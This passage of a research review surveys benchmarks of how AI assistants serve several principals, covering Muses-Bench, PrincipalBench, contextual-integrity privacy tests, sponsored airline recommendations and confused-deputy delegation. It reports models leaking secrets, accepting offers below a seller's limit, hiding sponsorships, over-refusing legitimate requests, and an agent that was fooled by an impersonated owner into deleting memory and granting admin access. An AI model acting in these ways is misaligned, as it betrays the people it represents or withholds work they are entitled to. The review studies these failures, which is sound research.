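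Stating the priority in words worked better than relying on which channel each instruction came through. When the experimenters labelled the two requirements and said in the user's message which had priority, obedience rose from 14 to 80 percent in Llama-3.1-70B and from 47 to 75 percent in GPT-4o. This is encouraging for the clinic, which has to write down its ranking of colleagues anyway.

If a test contained only conflicts, a model that ignored every user requirement would get a perfect score. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a five-level test that avoids this problem by including matched cases in which the lower-ranking text is compatible with the higher-ranking text, which a model should not refuse. Another set presents the same conflicts as plain text without markers, to measure how much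 the markers contribute.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared eight newer models and found that some favoured the system text, some favoured the user, and in others the channel made no difference. Within the Gemma 4 family, the system text had more influence in larger models. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but a linear readout of its activations could predict which instruction it would follow, and steering along a related direction raised the rate at which it followed the system text from 13 to 53 percent. The steering result covers one model and four kinds of conflict. It also doesn't show that the model represented the right ranking but failed to act on it, because a signal that predicts which instruction the model will follow need not encode which one it should follow.

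### A benchmark with several principals

Yang and colleagues built Muses-Bench to test models that serve several users at once, and ran 26 models on it. They describe the assistant's task as choosing, from the actions that a policy allows, the action $a$ with the highest total

$$w_1 U_1(a) + w_2 U_2(a) + \dots + w_N U_N(a).$$

Here $U_i(a)$ measures how well the action serves user $i$, given that user's private information and authority, and $w_i$ is the weight of that user's interests. The policy constrains the choice, and the actions it allows can depend on the information the users share.

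The constraint matters because weights alone would let junior staff outvote their superiors. Muses-Bench puts a chief executive at authority level 9 or 10 and a senior engineer at 4. If these levels were used as weights, three engineers making the same request would outweigh the executive by 12 to 10. The policy prevents this by ruling out any action that satisfies a lower-authority request at the expense of a conflicting higher-authority one. It also rules out revealing information to somebody without permission, even if that person would find it useful.

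Yang and colleagues fixed the weights and policies in advance for three scenarios, so those scenarios measure whether models follow a stated policy, not whether they can find a fair compromise.

The *instruction* scenario, which includes the conflict between a chief executive and an engineer mentioned earlier, has two parts. In 304 cases with two to ten users, the model only lists its choices. If $A$ is the set of accepted requests and $V$ the set of valid ones, the score is

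$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap V|}{|A| + |V|}.$$

A model that accepts three of four valid requests and one of four invalid requests scores $6/8$, or 75 percent. In another 1,298 cases, the model carries out the requests, and a program checks requirements such as a 100-word limit.

In the *access* scenario, the model guards a resource such as a salary database and has a list of the people who may see it. Over several rounds, unauthorised users may falsely claim authorisation, apply pressure or use role-play. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised users who get nothing from the model, and the utility score is the share of authorised users who receive the information. In the *meeting* scenario, the model has to find a time that suits all required attendees. In half of the 216 cases, it must ask them for some of their constraints.

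| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

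The best models are good at choosing which requests to follow, and models have improved a lot since Llama-3-8B. But a high score on one measure is a poor predictor of the score on another. GPT-5.6-Sol almost never released restricted information to people who shouldn't have it, but it also withheld the information from about four in ten of the people entitled to it.

Qwen3-4B scored 83.8 for choosing requests and 57.9 for carrying them out, and Yang and colleagues conclude that it often fails after choosing correctly. But the scores come from different sets of cases, and in the second set the model did not list its choices before it wrote, so some of the failures to carry out requests could have come from choosing the wrong ones.

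### How much of the loss comes from conflict

GPT-5.6-Sol carried out 94.2 percent of requirements when users' requests were compatible and 86.8 percent when they conflicted. Claude-Haiku-4.5 dropped from 86 percent to 62 percent. Conflict seems to be the cause, though the requests in the conflict cases might also be harder on their own. To check, an experimenter has to give the model the same requests without the other users.

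Yang and colleagues did this with four models. For the conflict cases, they gave each user with the highest authority a separate conversation.

| Model | Compatible requests: with others | Compatible: alone | Conflicting requests: with others | Conflicting: alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 90.9 | 87.3 | 73.6 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4 | 86.4 | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.3 | 61.0 | 49.7 | 55.5 |
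| Qwen3-30B | 69.0 | 66.9 | 60.2 | 71.2 |

With compatible requests, no model did better when only one user was present. GPT-5.2 scored 11 points lower on conflicting requests than on compatible ones, but it scored just as low on the conflicting requests with only one user present. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 did somewhat worse with one user, for reasons the experiment doesn't explain. Most of the apparent effect of conflict on these two models therefore seems to come from harder requests. In the other two models, competing users did lower scores, by about 6 points for GPT-4o-mini and 11 for Qwen3-30B.

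GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude-Haiku-4.5 were not among the four, so their declines may partly reflect harder requests. Yang and colleagues take the gap between compatible and conflicting cases as evidence that models don't reliably respect authority, but their control supports that only for the weaker models.

They also tried two remedies on the conflict cases. One added a written policy, with a verified register of everyone's identity, job and authority and a procedure for resolving conflicts. With this policy, Qwen3-30B improved by 7 points, Claude-Sonnet-4.5 got worse by 6, and the changes in the other two models were too small to distinguish from chance, so a clinic can't assume that a more detailed written policy will help.

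The other remedy was a filter that removed everybody except the users with the highest authority before the model saw the requests. Real offices rarely have such a filter, since building one requires knowing whose request should win. Yang and colleagues tried it on only two models. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 15 points but lowered Qwen3-30B's by 5, though that drop may be due to chance. Qwen3-30B had gained 11 points when each top-ranking user was alone. Yang and colleagues suggest that the filter removed context the model needed. Another possible explanation is that when several users share the top rank, the filter still leaves the model with more than one person to answer.

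### Permissions in company and in private

A simple way to combine the privacy and utility scores is to take the share of authorised users who got the information and subtract the share of unauthorised users who got it. A model that treats everyone alike scores 0 on this measure, whether it is generous or strict, and a perfect gatekeeper scores 100. By this measure, GPT-5.6-Sol scores about 60, Claude-Sonnet-5 about 75 and GLM-5.3 about 91. (The measure treats a leak and a refusal as equally bad, which would be wrong for a medical file.)

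Yang and colleagues reran the access cases with each user speaking to the model alone. The table gives the percentage of users who obtained the protected information.

| Model | Unauthorised: in company | Unauthorised: alone | Authorised: in company | Authorised: alone | Difference: in company | Difference: alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 21.7 | 10.4 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 75.7 | 89.6 |
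| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | 31.9 | 60.3 | 99.5 | 60.3 | 67.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.8 | 6.0 | 55.1 | 63.4 | 53.3 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.1 | 11.5 | 89.6 | 98.8 | 86.5 | 87.3 |

In group chats, GPT-5.2 disclosed nothing to unauthorised users but refused four in ten authorised ones. In private chats, it gave the information to nearly every authorised user and to a third of unauthorised ones. The group setting changed how readily it shared information with anyone much more than it changed how well it distinguished authorised from unauthorised users. A tester who saw only its perfect privacy score in group chats would badly misjudge how it behaves in private ones.

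Training may explain this. Yang and colleagues point out that training data usually contain a single user whom the model should satisfy. An attacker alone with the model is in that user's position, while the presence of other people may signal to the model that not everyone is entitled to an answer. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't fit Claude-Sonnet-4.5, which leaked more when other people were present.

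The utility score also counts an authorised user as served only if the answer contains the exact protected details, so a correct summary would count as a failure. This strictness can't explain most of GPT-5.2's refusals, since the model passed the same check 99.5 percent of the time when it was alone with the user.

Privacy also tended to decline as conversations went on. Claude-Sonnet-5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Even if every earlier leak still counts, a constant risk of 0.3 percent per round would have lowered the score only to about 97 after ten rounds, so the risk per round must have grown, perhaps because repeated attempts make the model less likely to refuse. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 lost 20 points over the conversation with other users present, compared with 7 when it faced the same attacker alone. GPT-5.2 again showed the reverse, losing nothing with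 other users present and 28 points alone.

The experimenters tried marking each speaker with a phrase such as "Ruth says", a name followed by a colon, or XML tags, which enclose each person's words between markers. Scores in the access scenario varied much less among these formats than among models. This suggests that clearer labels would not fix the leaks, at least where the existing labels are correct.

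In all these conversations, the protected information was in the model's context while unauthorised people asked for it. A clinic can use ordinary software to check who has logged in and give the model Leo's file only when that person is allowed to see it, so that nobody else can persuade the model to reveal it.

### Meetings and the number of people

In the meeting scenario, success fell and conversations grew longer as the number of participants rose from 2 to 20. This is consistent with the prediction that errors grow with the number of parties, but larger groups are harder even for a model whose tracking doesn't get worse. A model that respects each person's constraints 97 percent of the time, independently, will satisfy everybody in 94 percent of meetings with two people and 54 percent with twenty. Larger groups also tend to have fewer times that suit everyone. Yang and colleagues varied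 group size in this way only for meetings, so we can learn little about permissions from the result.

In a more informative control, every participant's constraints stayed the same, but a single organiser stated them all. Success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points in all four models. In the setting where all the constraints were available at the start, for example, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 63 to 94 percent.

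Yang and colleagues conclude that keeping track of separate principals is the main difficulty. But the control also removed bargaining and reluctance, because it replaced six simulated colleagues with a single organiser who answers from the calendars. The colleagues' behaviour affects the results, since success fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker model played them. The gain from having one organiser is therefore better read as an upper limit on how much tracking principals lowers success.

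### Job titles against formal authority

People in an office also convey authority informally, through titles and confidence. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes tests in which a single user message attributes one requirement to a chief executive and the opposite one to an intern. Other versions set a *Nature* article against a personal blog, or 90 percent of experts against a minority. Zeng reports that models strongly obey such cues, even though they often ignore the priority of system text over user text.

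Each test places both social cues inside one user message, so the chief executive's instructions never conflict with the system text. The results therefore don't establish that a title would override a formal rule. Following the executive may even be sensible when nothing else indicates who is in charge.

Yang and colleagues tested how models handle users whose job titles conflict with their formal rank. They gave each user a title and an authority number, then reassigned the numbers so that the most junior title had the highest. They stated in the instructions that authority followed responsibility for the task, not the title. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B did as well as before, while Claude-Sonnet-4.5's accuracy fell from 70.3 to 63.6 percent.

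For three of the four models, an explicit rule was enough to stop job titles from having an effect. If the clinic made Omar responsible for the schedule and Ruth, the director, asked for something else, an assistant that relied on titles like the fourth model would sometimes defer to Ruth, even though she had delegated the matter.

### Separating tracking, ranking and compliance

The experiment with job titles gives the clearest evidence of a ranking failure. The users' names and requests stayed the same, so there was no new reason to confuse one user with another. Most of the other errors are harder to classify.

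*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) similarly divides the task into identifying the instructions, resolving conflicts between them and writing a response that follows the result. Every instruction inherits the rank of the message it came in. This works for ranking channels, but if several users share a channel, an assistant can identify every instruction and still attribute Ruth's to Omar. It would then resolve the conflict wrongly because it failed to track who gave which instruction.

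GPT-5.2's low score for choosing requests could come from ranking. It accepted only 46 percent of the requests it could have accepted together, and found the complete set in 11 percent of cases. It may have treated compatible requests as conflicting, or refused out of general caution, as it did in the access scenario.

After the filter removed lower-ranking users, GPT-4o-mini still failed to meet 35 percent of the requirements. This is some evidence about compliance, since the remaining users had equal rank. In most of these cases the model did not comply or did not do the work at all, although it could still have mixed up two of those users.

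Errors in individual transcripts can be hard to categorize. In one meeting, a participant called Rupert told Llama-3-70B that he could manage only 11:00 or 14:00 on Wednesday because of system maintenance. The model acknowledged his maintenance, said it had found a time that suited him, and scheduled the meeting for 10:30. It either lost the times or overrode them to finish the task. This wasn't a simple swap error, because the model linked the maintenance to the right person.

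In another transcript, Claude-3.5-Haiku refused an unauthorised user access to a vault. After the user offered a pretext, it disclosed a secret session ID from the vault while still insisting that direct access was prohibited. It correctly treated the user as unauthorised and never ranked the user's request above the policy. However, it bound the permission to the wrong object by applying the prohibition to the vault but not to the information inside.

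The scores varied much less between attacks than between models. Comparing the attacks therefore did little to separate the causes, even though false claims of authorisation target tracking and pressure targets compliance.

An experimenter could separate the causes of error by first giving the model a correct list of who made each request, then telling it whose request prevails in each conflict, and measuring accuracy after each step. Any improvement after the first step would point to tracking failures, and any further improvement after the second would point to ranking failures. The remaining errors would come from non-compliance or inability. Yang and colleagues tested a written policy that supplied identities, ranks and a procedure all at once, so its mixed results can't be separated by cause.

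## Whose interests the agent serves when it deals with someone else

Ruth and Omar could both instruct the clinic's assistant, but Omar has no authority over Maya's assistant, though he can still ask it questions. If he asks the most she would pay, the most helpful answer for him is her limit of 120 dollars, and once he knows it he has little reason to accept less. An assistant that helps whoever is speaking would tell him, and so work against Maya, the person it represents.

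Li and Shi illustrate this with a used-car sale. The seller asks 15,000 dollars but would go as low as 12,000, and she tells the assistant not to reveal her minimum or how keen she is to sell. When a buyer asks for the lowest price, the assistant says 12,000 dollars. The buyer then makes a final offer of 11,500. The assistant accepts, although this is below the seller's minimum, and adds that she seems "pretty motivated", showing the buyer that pressure will probably work.

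The assistant in this example distinguishes the buyer from the seller, since it refers to the seller as "she" and offers to check with her. Either it fails to recognize that her demand for secrecy applies to the person now asking, or it recognizes this and answers anyway. Li and Shi blame sycophancy, a tendency to defer to the current speaker that models learn from human ratings, but they didn't test this explanation.

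In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measured how much such a leak hurts the principal by giving the counterparty a fixed script. Whenever the agent stated its principal's limit, the counterparty offered exactly that amount and held to it. A simple rule-based agent that kept the limit secret averaged 70 percent of the gain available above the limit. When Liu added one sentence disclosing the limit, the gain fell to zero. This is a worst case, since language models playing the counterparty often fail to exploit a disclosed limit.

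Liu then tested 17 open-weight language models, and 16 of them disclosed the limit more often than they agreed to terms beyond it. Keeping a limit secret is therefore a separate skill from staying within it. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48 percent involved a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality, so an agreement is poor evidence that the agent served its principal.

### Thirteen models on PrincipalBench

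Li and Shi built a benchmark called PrincipalBench, with 75 test conversations that cover six kinds of failure.

| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Leakage | Telling the buyer the seller's minimum |
| Capitulation | Accepting 11,500 dollars because the buyer threatens to leave |
| Posture | Hinting that the seller is keen, without naming a figure |
| Authoring | Drafting an advertisement that mentions she would take 12,000 |
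| Moderation | Exposing a third party, such as a witness who asked for anonymity |
| Over-refusal | Declining a harmless request, such as one for a bread recipe |

The main comparison used 36 items, each under three system prompts, for 108 conversations per model. A language model played the counterparty, and another judged whether the agent had done harm. The judge counted over-refusal as harm, so a high harm rate doesn't necessarily mean that the agent leaked secrets.

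Averaged over five runs, nine of the 13 models had harm rates of about 20 percent or less. The rates for the other four were 46 percent for GLM-4.6, 53.6 for GPT-5-mini, 71.1 for GPT-5 and 75.3 for Qwen3.5-27B. The three models with the highest rates refused legitimate requests in 67 percent of conversations, compared with 14 percent for the nine with the lowest, but leaked in only 3 percent, compared with 12 percent.

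After they finished training their own models, Li and Shi wrote 25 more items and could compare most of the 13 models on 24 of them. The better models stayed at or below 24 percent, while the three over-refusing ones rose to at least 76 percent, with GPT-5 at 93. The better models also leaked more often on the new items, in 18 percent of conversations, and refused wrongly in 9 percent.

The difference isn't between companies, since the older Qwen3-32B scored 16.5 percent. Instructions about loyalty didn't cause it either, because GPT-5 failed in 63 percent of conversations without them.

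Li's employer, Pine AI, sells agents of this kind and so has an interest in the problem. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8 ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the authors' spoken direction. Both are reasons to want an independent replication. The models tested include GPT-5, Llama 3.1 and versions of Gemini from 2.5 to 3.1, several of which now have successors. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, tested two newer models on a different benchmark and found that they still leaked information. In one rental negotiation, for example, GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget.

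### Two remedies and a trade-off

Li and Shi first tried a remedy in the form of a system prompt with seven rules, which they wrote after studying more than 50 failed conversations. The prompt instructs the agent to treat the counterparty as a stranger whose claims it can't verify, and to refuse without naming what it is withholding, because "I can't share their medical history" reveals that there is a history to share. Under the rules, the agent must also keep its public offers strictly inside the private limit and hold back any concession that the principal has authorised only as a last resort.

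The other remedy was to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate a larger one that had these rules in its prompt. Qwen3-8B held the conversations itself, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards the larger model's. The average number of harmful conversations fell from 47.8 to 39.2 out of 108, but a second judge's ratings showed almost no change (42.6 to 41.4), so the improvement is uncertain.

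Li and Shi found that each remedy tended to reduce either leaks or refusals while increasing the other. No version of the models they plotted did well on both. Further attempts, including reinforcement learning and four times as much training data, didn't help. They conclude that the trade-off is a structural limit. Similarly, when Liu gave the seven rules to Qwen3.5-9B, the model committed fewer breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59 to 26 percent.

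We should expect such a trade-off from a remedy that only changes how willing a model is to disclose things. To reduce both errors, the model has to get better at telling which requests it should grant.

Huang and colleagues seem to have achieved some of this. They trained small models to negotiate against another language model, the opponent, which had no access to the principal's private information and tried to reconstruct it from the replies. If $s_i$ measures how much of secret $i$ the opponent could recover, from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is a weight from 1 to 3 for how damaging that secret is, the leakage is

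$$L = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose Maya's price limit has weight 3, the date Leo comes home has weight 2, and the name of a rival clinic has weight 1. A reply that gives away only the date has a leakage of $2/6$, or 0.33. The training reward was progress on the task minus half the leakage, so an agent that stayed silent would get zero reward.

On PrincipalBench, this training cut a 4-billion-parameter model's over-refusals from 45 to 12 out of 108, while its leaks went from 13 to 11. The drop in leaks is too small to mean much, but leaks didn't rise as refusals fell, so the trade-off seen with Li and Shi's own remedies doesn't always occur.

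### A label that says who is reading

As a side effect, the seven rules made the agent refuse requests from its own principal. It did so on 9 of 12 items written to test for this, for example when she asked for help drafting her self-review. Li and Shi then put a label in front of each message to show whether the reader was the principal or a third party. Refusals fell to 3 out of 12, and the label still worked when the counterparty tried to forge one.

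The main benchmark also included a condition with both the rules and the label. The table averages the harm rates that Li and Shi report for a single run of each model.

| Models | No loyalty instructions | Seven rules | Seven rules and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine better models | 15% | 16% | 15% |
| GLM-4.6 | 43% | 61% | 43% |
| The three over-refusing models | 60% | 75% | 65% |

On average, the rules made no difference to the better models and made the others worse, and the label mostly undid that damage. (Individual models varied. The rules halved the harm rate of Qwen3-32B, from 25 to 12 percent.)

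This comparison comes closest in the study to testing binding, because the label supplies the information that a model with a tracking failure would lack. Li and Shi infer that the agent had mistaken its principal for the counterparty. But the label identified the principal, explained that "do not reveal" applies only to third parties, and told the agent to produce in full whatever she asked for. Any of these could have reduced the refusals.

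At least three explanations remain. The model may mistake the principal for the counterparty. It may know who she is but keep the secret from everyone, which is also a binding failure, because it ties the prohibition to the fact alone rather than to the fact and a recipient. Or it may be cautious about such requests in general. An experiment could separate these explanations by having the principal ask for a summary of her own notes and varying one factor at a time.

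| Change | Takes the principal for the counterparty | Treats secrets as secret from everyone | Is cautious in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the reader, with no other instructions | Fewer refusals | No change | No change |
| Explain only that secrets are for withholding from outsiders | No change | Fewer refusals | No change |
| Remove the counterparty and everything marked secret | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | No change |

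Li and Shi acknowledge that they didn't run a control without a counterparty, so they can't tell whether the over-refusing models are especially wary in these settings or wary everywhere. Some of the refusals can't come from mistaking the principal for someone else. In the recipe item, a colleague asks for the recipe, and the principal has told the agent to share it with him. An agent that identified everyone correctly should answer, so a refusal points to caution or to ignoring the instruction.

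If the agent has fully swapped the seller and the buyer, it should make errors with both, as in the test with exchanged names. It would refuse to tell the seller her own minimum price but would tell the buyer. An agent that refuses to tell either of them has not swapped them.

### Privacy tests in which the recipient matters

The visiting nurse needs Leo's medication list, but the stranger who emailed Maya must not have it. *Contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy that Nissenbaum published in 2004, distinguishes such cases by whether the flow of information suits its context. That depends on who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it was shared.

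ConfAIde, a benchmark from 2023, applied this theory to language models and found that they revealed things people would keep to themselves. In its hardest conversational scenarios, one person has confided a secret to another, and the model has to judge whether a third person may hear it. But these are short vignettes in which nobody presses the model to disclose anything.

Later benchmarks put agents into negotiations. *MAGPIE* (2025) has 200 scenarios in which agents can't reach the best outcome without sharing private information with one another. *PiSAs* (2026) points out that MAGPIE attaches a penalty to each private item without judging who may receive it. An agent would therefore look the same whether it told a secret to the right colleague or the wrong one. *PiSAs* makes a similar criticism of tests with only two parties, where "hidden from the other agent" and "inappropriate to share"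 always coincide. To find out whether a model has bound a permission to a person, a test needs at least two possible recipients with different permissions.

*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) uses a more demanding design. It varies whether the situation calls for the information and whether the person asking has a legitimate role, and sharing is right only if both conditions hold. In one type of scenario, the person is entitled to the information only in a different context. For example, Omar might need Leo's medication list to brief a nurse, but not to negotiate a price. A model that treated Omar as allowed to see the list in every context would fail these scenarios.

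*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 everyday tasks, such as sending a shopping list to a colleague. Each scenario specified what the message must include and what it must leave out for that recipient. On average, the agents leaked prohibited information in 67.9 percent of scenarios. Gemini-3.1-Pro did the task in 97 percent of cases and leaked in 98 percent, while Claude-Opus-4.7 did it in 81 percent and leaked in 14 percent. The averages overstate how often agents leak in ordinary use, because the researchers selected scenarios in which other models had leaked.

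Goel and Gurevych also correct for refusals by dividing the leakage rate by the share of scenarios an agent attempts. One agent leaked in 18.8 percent of scenarios but declined 41.9 percent of them, so it leaked in 32.4 percent of those it attempted.

Only 24 of the 117 scenarios mainly concern the choice of recipient. In most of the others, the agent receives a vague request or sees private items next to the ones it needs. Many of the leaks may therefore come from the agent including too much information regardless of the recipient, rather than from confusing one recipient with another.

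Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, tested whether four older models with 7 to 8 billion parameters internally represent who receives information. Linear classifiers applied to the models' internal states almost perfectly identified which of five types of recipient a text described. Yet one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, leaked private information in 42.5 percent of 200 role-play scenarios. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models represent privacy norms but fail to act on them, which would be a compliance failure.

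The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The types of recipient differed in wording, so a classifier could succeed by detecting the word for the recipient, even if the model had not connected that person with a permission. The leakage figure is more informative. Sharing was appropriate in half of the scenarios, and the model followed the norm in 57.5 percent overall. If only inappropriate sharing counted as a leak, the model shared in 85 of the 100 scenarios where it should not have, and made no mistakes in the 100 where sharing was appropriate. This pattern suggests that the model shares information with nearly everyone rather than confusing particular people.

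Models may also handle privacy differently when they act than when they answer questions about it. *IDP-Bench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, PrivacyLens, that often found such differences. So even if Maya's assistant can correctly explain why a stranger shouldn't have the list, it might still send it.

### When the company wants something else

The company that deploys the assistant may also have interests that differ from the user's. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as travel assistants for a company that earns commission from certain airlines. The system prompt suggested favouring those airlines but didn't require it. A user asked for help choosing between two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much.

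Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 for GPT-5.1, 37 for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the expensive option 64 percent of the time to users who seemed well off and 49 percent of the time to users who seemed poor.

A model that recommended the sponsored flight may have correctly distinguished the company from the user and followed the company's instructions. The company wrote the system prompt, and published hierarchies rank its instructions above a user's, within limits. These recommendations therefore don't show that the models confused the two.

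Two further results are harder to defend on these grounds. When the model brought up the sponsored flight after a user had already chosen another, it failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65 percent of cases on average. When the experimenters instructed GPT-5.1 to act only in the customer's interest, the rate at which it recommended the sponsored flight often exceeded 90 percent.

Wu and colleagues also varied the commission (1, 10 or 20 percent) and the user's wealth. They modelled the value that a model places on a purchase as

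$$U_{\text{agent}} = \beta\, U_{\text{user}} + \gamma\, U_{\text{company}},$$

where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ express how much it cares about each side. Most models took account of what the price meant to the user, but they responded less consistently to the size of the commission. If they had adopted the company's profit as their goal, a larger commission should have mattered more. They seem instead to have followed a suggestion to promote certain airlines, whatever it was worth to the company. (Some models recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission had little room to make a difference.)

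Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment with 12 models, ten of them open-weight. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1 percent. The request didn't change who the parties were or whose instructions ranked higher, so most of the sponsored recommendations probably didn't come from a tracking failure.

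The table doesn't protect users in general, because a user has to know there is something to compare. In another scenario, the assistant had instructions to promote payday lenders, and the user described being in financial distress. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a lender in all 200 trials. Maier and colleagues also show how easily such measurements can go wrong. In their first attempt, the model that classified the answers ran out of space, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7 percent, when they had expected about 65 percent.

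In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue that developers and deployers should have a legal duty to act in the user's best interests within the delegated task. They doubt that disclosure is enough, because users don't see the options an agent rejected. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) adds that correcting a model's answers doesn't remove the conflict of interest as long as the developer profits from decisions that affect users. By this argument, an assistant could represent Maya's role perfectly and still serve her badly, because somebody else decided how much her interests should count.

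### Telling the principal from the beneficiary

None of the tests in this section checks whether an agent can tell its principal apart from the person the task is for. Liu defines loyalty as acting for the principal's benefit, which merges the two roles. Huang and colleagues treat third parties' welfare as a limit on what the agent may do for its principal, not as the purpose of the task. Chen and colleagues would class Leo as a "non-user", along with anyone whose voice an assistant happens to pick up.

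The moderation items in PrincipalBench come closest to testing whether an agent can distinguish the person whose instructions it follows from the person whose interests it serves. In one, a security officer tells the agent to protect a witness who fears retaliation. But the officer and the witness want the same thing, so an agent that only obeyed its principal would pass. A useful test needs a case where the two people want different things.

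Suppose that Maya's errand leaves the time of day open. Her diary shows that mornings suit her, but Leo prefers afternoons, and the clinic offers both at the same price. Leo then messages the assistant, telling it to offer Omar 130 dollars, which is above Maya's limit. The assistant must decide which time to choose and whether to make the offer, and the two decisions together show how it has assigned the roles.

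| Roles the assistant assigns | Offers 130 dollars on Leo's word | Time it books |
|---|---|---|
| Maya is principal, Leo is beneficiary | No | Afternoon |
| Maya is both | No | Morning |
| Leo is both | Yes | Afternoon |
| Leo is principal, Maya is beneficiary | Yes | Morning |

Only the first row is right. An assistant that followed the second row would still pass PrincipalBench's checks for leaks, broken limits and refusals, because it would disclose nothing, keep to the limit and do everything Maya asks.

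An assistant could pass a single version by luck, or by always booking afternoons and never raising an offer. The experimenter should therefore write four versions, one for each combination of who gives the instructions and pays (Maya or Leo) and who the care is for (Maya or Leo). The experimenter should also swap the preferred times in half of the trials. Some trials should include a higher offer that the principal has approved, so that an assistant can't get full marks by refusing every increase.

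If the assistant fails, the experimenter can add one sentence: "Maya gives the instructions, and the care is for Leo." If it then chooses correctly, it probably failed to work out the roles from the conversation. If it still books mornings, it may have the roles right but give too much weight to the person who pays.

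## Passing permission from one agent to another

Suppose Maya tells her assistant to prepare an agreement with the clinic within her 120-dollar limit, but not to sign it until she has read it. The assistant hands the job to a booking agent, which calls the clinic's scheduling service. Before making that call, the booking agent must be told that it is acting for Maya and that she has approved a price of up to 120 dollars but has not yet given permission to sign.

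An agent further down a chain often sees only what the agent above it wrote. If the assistant writes "Arrange two visits a week with Omar's clinic, up to 120 dollars", the message is correct but omits the restriction on signing. Nested roles may be hard to bind even when all the information is present, and an agent in a chain may never receive some of it.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example of this problem. A company that sold computer time had a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission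 to write there.

Hardy explains that the compiler "serves two masters". The company authorized it to write statistics and the user authorized it to write debugging output, but it could not indicate which authority it was using when it opened a file. This is a binding failure, because the system recorded the compiler's permissions but not which task each one was for.

The company first added a command for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, which are unforgeable references that each identify a thing and permit some use of it. The user gives the compiler a capability to write to a file instead of typing the file's name. A user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no such capability to give.

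*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem for AI agents. Let $R$ be the set of pairs $(s, x)$ such that party $s$ may access resource $x$. An agent $a$ working for user $u$ is a confused deputy when it accesses $x$ although

$$(u, x) \notin R \quad\text{and}\quad (a, x) \in R.$$

For example, an employee might ask for everyone's salary, and the agent might use its own administrative access to look them up.

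Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested a version with two agents. An employee's assistant passed a legitimate planning question to a specialist agent in human resources, finance or security. The specialist could read more than the employee was allowed to see. Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs. Each of the ten models leaked in at least one of its nine runs, and four leaked in all nine. The specialist never asked what the employee was allowed to see, although it could have.

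The assistant also failed as a safeguard, passing on 70 of the specialist's 73 disclosures. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that agents behave this way because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever sends them an instruction.

In the human resources runs, colleagues' performance ratings leaked to the employee 21 times out of 30, but their pay never did. The specialists may have judged how sensitive each fact was in general, rather than whether this employee was allowed to see it. If so, they tied the prohibition to the fact alone. An agent that keeps a principal's secret from that same principal may be doing the same.

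Ma and colleagues then changed the software to pass the employee's verified permissions along with the question. In 20 new runs with one model, nothing leaked and the employee always got an answer. Twenty runs are too few to rule out a leak rate as high as 14 percent, but the improvement was large and did not require a better model.

### Agents that obeyed strangers

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead agents that had their own email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord. Each agent had an owner, who corresponds to the principal, but the agents carried out most requests from other people if the requests didn't look harmful. One agent gave a researcher who wasn't its owner a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him.

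These cases don't all have the same cause. One is a clear tracking failure, in which a researcher changed her display name to that of an agent's owner. In their existing channel, the agent noticed that her account number was wrong and refused. She then opened a new private channel, where the agent could not see the earlier conversation, and it accepted her as the owner. It deleted its memory files and gave her administrative access.

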